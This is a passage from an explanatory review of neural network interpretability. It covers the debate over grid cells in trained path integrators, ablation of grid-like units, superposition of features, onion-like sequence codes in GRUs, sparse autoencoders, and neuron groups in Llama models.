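| Target shape | Fourier transform | Power at k = 0 | Highest peak elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bump | exp(−k²/2) | 1 | None |
| Narrow bump minus a wide bump of equal height | exp(−k²/2) − 2·exp(−2k²) | 1 | 0.14 at k = 1.18 |
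| Narrow bump minus a wide bump of equal area | exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²) | 0 | 0.22 at k = 0.96 |

Only the equal-area shape favours a repeating pattern. The pattern's wavelength is 2π/0.96, or about 6.5, times the width of the narrow bump, so a width of 12 centimetres gives a wavelength of 78 centimetres. The wavelength is proportional to the width, which agrees with the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that the target's width determined the grid's spacing.

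The difference of softmaxes resembles the equal-area shape because a softmax makes each bump's values add up to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that Sorscher's group had described the equal-height version in its papers but used softmaxes in its code. When they trained networks on the equal-height version, no grids appeared.

In two dimensions, waves in every direction can have the same power, so many patterns reconstruct the targets equally well. The penalty on negative activity then favours three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice. Broad targets favour a few waves parallel to the walls, which add up to a square lattice like those that Cueva and Wei found.

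### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group argued that their theory already accounted for the new results. They also reported that differences of softmaxes reliably produced grid cells at widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, and released code that produced lattices from simple Gaussian targets.

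The appeal to theory is a serious defence, because a researcher who can derive in advance which settings should produce a lattice is testing a prediction rather than trying settings until a lattice appears. Sorscher and colleagues also state in their 2023 paper that non-negative activity and targets with an inhibited surround are essential.

In their rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the theory is about the targets, not path integration. Simple networks that receive no velocity signal can develop the same lattices if they learn to reproduce these targets. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their sweep with 4,096 units, the number used in the reply, and grid cells were again highly sensitive to the target's width. The lattices from Gaussian targets were square and depended on heavy dropout, a high learning rate and a particular optimiser, though networks could track position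 well without these settings. The lattices appeared in a layer after the LSTM, and the LSTM's own units had none.

The theory's conditions are not sufficient either. Most networks trained on differences of Gaussians had no lattice, even with settings for which the theory predicts one.

Both groups accept that the target strongly affects whether grid cells appear. They disagree about whether it is fair to summarise the results as "networks trained to path integrate develop grid cells". That summary is misleading unless it specifies the targets, because most of the networks in the sweep tracked position without grid cells.

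*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the field, is more favourable to the original claim. It concludes that recurrent networks trained to path-integrate "naturally generate a module of grid cells", a module being a group of cells with the same spacing. However, one of its main examples was trained on differences of Gaussians. The review also reports that an objective rewarding only a good code for position is enough to produce hexagonal patterns, but their axes point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns the axes.

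### Removing the grid-like units

Banino and colleagues built their network into an agent that had to find a hidden goal and earned 10 points for each visit. A second LSTM chose the agent's actions. It received the current activity of the linear layer and a stored copy of that activity from the last visit to the goal. They trained the agent with a random 20 percent of the stored values silenced so that it could still work with units missing.

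In the best-performing agent, the researchers silenced the quarter of the stored values that came from the units with the highest grid scores. The agent then averaged 126.1 points, 17 percent less than the 152.5 it averaged when they silenced a random quarter. The difference equals between two and three visits to the goal per episode.

The researchers excluded units strongly tuned to head direction from the random group to preserve that signal, which protected the control condition from one kind of damage. A more serious problem is that the random group could include units with little information about location. Such units would have low grid scores and be of little use for finding a goal, whether or not a lattice is better than any other spatial pattern. The result shows that this agent used the units with high grid scores, but not that the hexagonal pattern made them useful.

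In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* (2021), Nayebi, Attinger, Sorscher and colleagues tested more directly whether "heterogeneous" units, those with no clean pattern, matter less. Most neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex are heterogeneous in this sense. The researchers used an LSTM and a simpler gated network called a UGRNN, both trained to track position. From each they removed either the grid-like units, the border-like units or an equal number of heterogeneous units, which they drew at random 100 times.

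Removing units never reduced performance by more than about 4 percent, even though the grid-like units made up 21 to 24 percent of the layer and the border-like units 16 to 20 percent. With strict thresholds for classifying units as grid-like or border-like, removing these units did about as much harm as removing heterogeneous ones. With a lenient threshold, removing grid-like units did slightly more harm than removing heterogeneous units in the UGRNN and slightly less in the LSTM.

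These results give no reason to think that a clean pattern makes a unit especially important for tracking position. But the networks were so redundant that the test could hardly have detected a difference. Removing half or three quarters of the layer would make any difference easier to detect.

Nayebi and colleagues also found that, in most architectures, the distribution of grid scores resembled that of mouse neurons more closely before training than after. The main exception was the UGRNN that best predicted the mouse recordings. A realistic distribution of scores is therefore weak evidence that training on the task produced it.

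### Choosing the network as well as the unit

The 2022 sweep shows that grid-like units can depend on the choice of training settings, a form of selection that counting units within a single network can't detect. Banino and colleagues found grid-like units in 100 runs out of 100, so the true success rate with their settings is very likely above 96 percent, but the units disappeared when they turned off dropout. Retraining with new seeds protects against a lucky starting point, but not against settings that happen to favour the result. Researchers can choose such settings unintentionally, for example by adjusting a network only until its units look familiar. The sweep shows that most of the settings it covered would have given a different result, but it can't show whether the original studies selected their settings this way.

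This criticism applies less to the famous cells in language models. These models are trained to predict the next character in a text, a target that nobody designed to produce quotation cells. Karpathy and his co-authors also had no known pattern from the brain to match. Predicting a closing quotation mark well requires information about whether a quotation is open, whereas a network can track position without a hexagonal lattice.

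Other choices could still matter. Radford and colleagues, for example, chose their training text with sentiment in mind. Network size, the optimiser and dropout might also affect whether a network tracks open quotations with one cell or many. Researchers could test this by counting the quotation cells in character-level LSTMs trained with a range of these settings, using several seeds for each.

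## From distributed codes to the superposition argument

Whether a network tracks open quotations with one cell or with many may depend on how much else it has to store. If it tracks more properties than it has cells, not every property can have its own cell. This has become the main theoretical argument against analysing networks one unit at a time. The argument grew out of work on image networks and transformers. In hindsight, the many uninterpretable cells in recurrent networks look like early evidence for it, though there are other explanations for them.

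### Cars stored in dog detectors

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers generated images to excite this neuron as strongly as possible, the images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron was detecting these different things rather than a subtle feature that cats and cars share. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated features polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret, because if two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

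Another part of the network suggested how such neurons arise. One layer had a clean car detector, which responded to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The car signal then went to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs, and that layer had no car detector of its own. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

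Polysemanticity is something observed in a unit, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that has its own direction in the layer's activation space.

### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two units is enough to show how this works. Suppose it has to record three features: whether the text is inside a quotation, inside a bracket or inside a web address. Each feature gets a direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

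quotation (1, 0), bracket (−0.5, 0.87), web address (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activity is the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. It then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Elhage and colleagues trained many versions of this model, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Here, the columns of W are the three directions and the bias b is zero.

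| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bracket | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Web address | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Quotation and bracket | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings of −0.5 are interference, the effect of an active feature on the readings of the others. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference, so the layer has stored three features perfectly in two units. When two equally strong features are active, both still give positive readings, but at half their value. If their strengths differ, the weaker one can be lost. For example, a quotation at 1 and a bracket at 0.4 give readings of 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU turns the second into zero.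 When all three are active and equally strong, the activity of the two units is the same as when no feature is active.

The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. The average squared error, added up over the three readings, is

1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a unit each and always guess the average value for the third, which gives an error of p(1 − p). If each feature is active 5 percent of the time (p = 0.05), sharing has an error of 0.004 and separate units have an error of 0.048. The errors are equal at p = 1/3, and separate units are better above that.

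Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of switch in trained networks that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds 0.31 to each neighbour's reading. A ReLU alone doesn't remove this positive interference. A negative bias can cancel it, but also makes weak features look weaker than they are.

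In the three-feature example, unit 1 goes up for quotations and down for both brackets and web addresses. Unit 2 distinguishes brackets from web addresses but doesn't respond to quotations. Rotating the coordinates can't give each feature its own axis, because there are three features and only two axes.

The choice of readout also matters, because a linear probe can underestimate what a layer stores. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discuss an even smaller case with two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of their variation, but any linear readout misses at least half.

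### Why reading units one at a time should fail

Elhage and colleagues argue from three premises. The first is that networks represent features as directions. The second is that there are more useful features than units. For example, large language models encode facts about people who are barely famous, and probably about more such people than the models have neurons. The third is that most of these features are sparse, so interference between them does little harm. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) combines the last two premises by stating that the number of neurons is far larger than the number of features active at once and far smaller than the total number of features.

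If these premises hold, some cells must respond to many features. Suppose a layer of 700 cells represents 7,000 features. At most 700 features could each have a cell that responds to nothing else, and that would leave no cells for the other 6,300. If 600 features had such cells, the other 6,400 would have to share the remaining 100. Describing every cell by one property would therefore miss most of what the layer represents.

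The argument allows for some units that are not polysemantic. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When features were active at least 30 percent of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 3 percent, a few neurons were highly polysemantic, and at 0.1 percent all of them were. Between these extremes, networks contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, and the single-feature neurons tended to serve the most important features.

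Quotations, line position and grammatical number are common in text and useful for predicting it. On this account, such properties are the most likely to get a dedicated cell, even in a network where most cells are shared. The famous cells that track them are therefore not evidence against superposition, and they are a poor guide to how the network stores rarer things, such as the spelling of a particular surname.

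Many of the toy network's neurons also had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from the main feature, and the others appear only at lower activations. This is another reason to distrust descriptions based on top examples.

The experiments show that superposition occurs in small networks trained on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far the results extend to real networks, and listed a statistical test for superposition among the open questions. As evidence that the results may extend, they noted that real networks have the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons that the toy results predict. This evidence is fairly weak, because other explanations of polysemantic neurons also predict a mixture.

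### Did recurrent networks foreshadow the argument?

Karpathy estimated that about 95 percent of cells had no clear description, and a classifier could detect sentiment almost as well without the sentiment neuron. Both findings suggest that a list of interpretable units leaves out most of what a network represents, which is also the practical conclusion of the superposition argument.

But neither finding requires more features than units. The earlier three-unit distributed code represented only two properties, yet none of its units had a simple description. Similarly, a network of 700 cells that tracked 100 properties along rotated directions might have no readable cells, even with 600 dimensions to spare. Elhage and colleagues also note that a code can involve every neuron in every input without any superposition. For the same reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap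 between feature directions rather than by how single neurons behave.

A cell can also be unreadable because nobody has thought of the right description, as with the vertical rails in Mu and Andreas's image network.

The results of deleting the sentiment neuron are consistent with superposition, even though redundancy at first seems to be evidence against it. A network that stores sentiment in several units uses more dimensions than it needs, whereas superposition is a way of using fewer. But a feature in superposition can be spread thinly over hundreds of units, so a classifier could still read it after losing one. The information would also survive if the network used exact copies or a rotated code, so the results don't distinguish between the three.

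To tell these apart, a researcher would have to show that a network separately represents and uses more features than it has units. For the sentiment network, that means more than 4,096 features, and the studies of recurrent units tested far fewer properties. The bracket network of Suzgun and colleagues, for which the full list of necessary properties is known, needed six counts and had eight units.

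The published history doesn't support a direct line of descent either. Elhage and colleagues say the hypothesis arose to explain polysemantic neurons, and they trace it to *Zoom In*, which studied an image network. They cite the 2015 cells and the sentiment neuron as examples of interpretable neurons, and the critical papers by Morcos and by Donnelly and Roegiest as scepticism about such neurons, not as evidence for superposition.

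*Zoom In* (2020) cites the 2015 paper and compares pictures of the inside of neural networks to the first views through a microscope. In it, Olah and colleagues wrote that thousands of hours of study had convinced them that neurons, or in some cases other directions, are typically understandable. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues reported that clean neurons seemed to be rare in large language models.

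Evidence from recurrent networks had already suggested that single units give an incomplete picture, but not that this happens because networks have fewer dimensions than features to represent.

### Older ideas about shared codes

Theorists had come closer to that reason decades earlier. In the 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described codes in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. They showed that units with broad, overlapping ranges can together distinguish far more values than there are units. They also warned that this works only if the items present at one time are sparse, because items crowded together become hard to tell apart. This is essentially the trade-off in the three-feature example.

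*Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models* (Smolensky, 1986) treats concepts as patterns of activity, so one can describe a network's state by either its units or its concepts. Arora and colleagues cite it for the point that concepts need not correspond to individual neurons. Smolensky's account, like the rotated code, doesn't require more concepts than units.

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) used "superposition" in a different sense in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*. The catastrophe is that several patterns active at once in the same units can add up to an ambiguous blend. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience with 16 coloured shapes. Four units that are either on or off can give each shape its own pattern. But if shape 1 is 0001 and shape 2 is 0010, the two together turn on the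 same units as shape 3, 0011. With one unit per shape, every combination is unambiguous.

Bowers and his co-authors trained recurrent networks to hold several words in memory at once using the same units. The networks learned units selective for single letters and words, and they developed more of these units when they had to hold more words at once. This work offers a theory of why selective units exist, whereas the 2022 superposition argument offers one for why they are often missing.

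The two arguments are more compatible than their names suggest, because both imply that sharing units is harmful when items are active at the same time. Bowers and colleagues chose a task in which items are always active together, whereas Elhage and colleagues studied features that seldom are. From either argument, one would expect a character-level LSTM to use separate cells for properties that overlap in time, such as an open quotation and the position in the line, and shared cells for properties that hardly ever occur together. The dedicated number units are consistent with this, because they matter most when the network has to keep one noun's number while reading another noun. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction across many properties in one network.

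### A code without directions

The superposition argument replaces units with directions, but a recurrent network can also use codes made of neither. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. The smallest network, with 48 units, repeated 95 percent of the sequences without a mistake, and those with 128 or more units were essentially perfect.

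The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence has its own set of directions. To test this, they searched for a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the values in some positions' dimensions with values from another sequence, and checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with the other sequence's symbols at those positions and no other changes. A second version of the test assigned dimensions to pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table shows how often each kind of change had the intended effect.

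| Assumed code | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A different scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The last row came from looking at the gates. In a network of 64 units, the gates that let in new information closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. In simplified form, the network stores the sequence a, b, c as

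a + 0.1·b + 0.01·c

where a, b and c are vectors that stand for the symbols. The strongest component is a, so the network outputs a first. It then receives its own output as the next input and subtracts that component, which leaves b as the strongest. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. No fixed direction belongs to the second position, because any direction that picks up b at that scale also picks up a and c. Probes that tried to read the whole sequence at once failed, even non-linear ones, while a probe that decoded one symbol at a time and fed it back succeeded.

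They attribute the onion code to a shortage of dimensions. Giving every combination of symbol and position its own direction would take about 300 directions in a 64-dimensional space, whereas the onion code needs only 30. This recurrent network therefore faced the kind of shortage that the superposition argument describes, but it used a non-linear code instead of superposition. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that networks would tend not to use non-linear codes, and had asked for experiments on the question.

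The result is a convincing but narrow counterexample to the idea that all features are directions. An onion code suits a memory that the network reads in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues doubt that it could serve as general storage. The last row of the table shows that changing the scale also worked in large networks that had separate directions, so passing that test alone doesn't prove that a network uses the onion code. In the largest network, individual gates closed sharply at different times, which gave each position its own group of units. With enough units, gates again favoured a code that one can partly read from single units.

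### Learned dictionaries of directions

If features are directions and outnumber the units, a researcher needs a way to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, whose approximation of a layer's activity x has the form

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

where each d is a learned direction and each f says how strongly that feature is active. The number of features n is usually much larger than the number of units. A first layer computes every f from x with a ReLU, so none is negative. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the f values, which drives most of them to zero. In the three-feature example, the activity lies mostly along three rays from the origin, and a dictionary with three directions could learn one for each.

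*Scaling Monosemanticity* applied this to Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the layer's activity. But 2, 35 and 65 percent of the features in the three dictionaries were dead, meaning never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live ones. The number of live features depends so heavily on the dictionary size the researchers chose that it can't serve as a count of the features in the model.

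An ordinary sparse autoencoder could be trained on an LSTM's state without modification, because that state is a vector. Newer recurrent language models store a matrix instead. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, adapted the method to them. In one of these designs, Gated DeltaNet, every token updates the state S as follows:

S_t = α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The factor in brackets removes some of what was already stored under a key k, and the last term then writes a value v under that key. The forget gate α is a single number for the whole matrix, whereas an LSTM has one for every cell, so the network can't use it to clear one entry and keep the rest. An important reason for dedicated cells in LSTMs therefore doesn't apply here.

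WriteSAE learns a dictionary of small writes with the same form as k vᵀ. To test them, Young replaced one of the network's own writes with the best-fitting write from the dictionary and measured the change in the final predictions. At 92.4 percent of 4,851 positions, the replacement changed the predictions less than deleting the write did.

But a replacement can beat deletion and still change the network's predictions substantially. In one layer, the median KL divergence from the original predictions (zero if nothing has changed) fell only from 2.82 with deletion to 2.07 with the learned write. The learned write did much better in another layer, where the median fell from 1.09 to 0.40. Beating deletion also doesn't show that a dictionary entry captures what the network wrote, because one entry was nearly orthogonal to the writes it replaced (cosine similarity 0.01) and still beat deletion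 93 percent of the time. In a larger model of the same family, the replacements did no better than chance.

Only 316 of the dictionary's 2,048 entries for one part of the network were ever active on the validation text. Retraining the dictionary from another random starting point produced similar numbers of entries of each general type, but fewer than 1 percent of the individual entries reappeared. A sentiment neuron does not vary in this way, because it is part of the network itself.

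Dictionaries for transformers have this problem too. A dictionary can reproduce a layer's activity well without establishing which features the layer has. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on small samples of a model's activity with one trained on 500 million tokens. The autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity nearly as well, but only 2 percent of its features had a close match in the one trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

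High interpretability scores don't close that gap. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. And a dictionary can only find codes made of directions, so it would presumably miss the onion code.

### The case for keeping neurons

Single neurons have some practical advantages over learned features. They require no extra training, and an experimenter can alter one without adding a dictionary's approximation error. The usual objection to using neurons is that explaining any behaviour takes far too many of them.

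Arora and colleagues tested this objection on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked neurons by their estimated influence, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activity to see whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also ran the reverse test, fixing only the top neurons. For the same accuracy, they needed as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence.

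Earlier comparisons measured the output of each feed-forward layer, which is a linear mixture of its neurons and has no privileged basis. This was the main reason they favoured autoencoders. Measuring the neurons directly after the activation function made the sets about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap. Similarly, a researcher who looks at a linear layer after an LSTM may wrongly conclude that the LSTM's cells have no clear roles.

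These results cover only four sentence templates, and influential neurons aren't necessarily interpretable, even when there are few of them. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They recorded which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were most influential on each of ten million prompts, and grouped those that kept appearing together. They then tested on new prompts whether removing each group changed the prediction, and whether keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction.

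One group of six neurons in six layers favours words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed most predictions drastically (median KL divergence 4.99), while removing six random neurons made almost no difference. Keeping only these six and four generally active neurons, and removing the other 86,000 or so in those layers, hardly changed the predictions (0.053). Another group, of 32 neurons, helps to close parentheses, similar to what some of the famous recurrent cells seemed to do.

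In the "an" group, removing any one neuron did almost no damage, but removing several did a lot. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. As with the two quotation cells that compensate for each other, removing neurons one at a time would not have revealed the group. In recurrent networks too, the natural next step after studying single cells may be to study small sets of cells, before learned directions.

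It is still unclear how much of a model's behaviour such groups cover. On 10.3 percent of new prompts, at least one group passed the tests, but it often accounted for the contribution of only some of the model's layers. When Shilov and colleagues required a group to account for twelve or more layers, the share fell to 3.3 percent. On the other prompts, the model may spread its computation over too many neurons for this approach, or the search may have missed the right groups.
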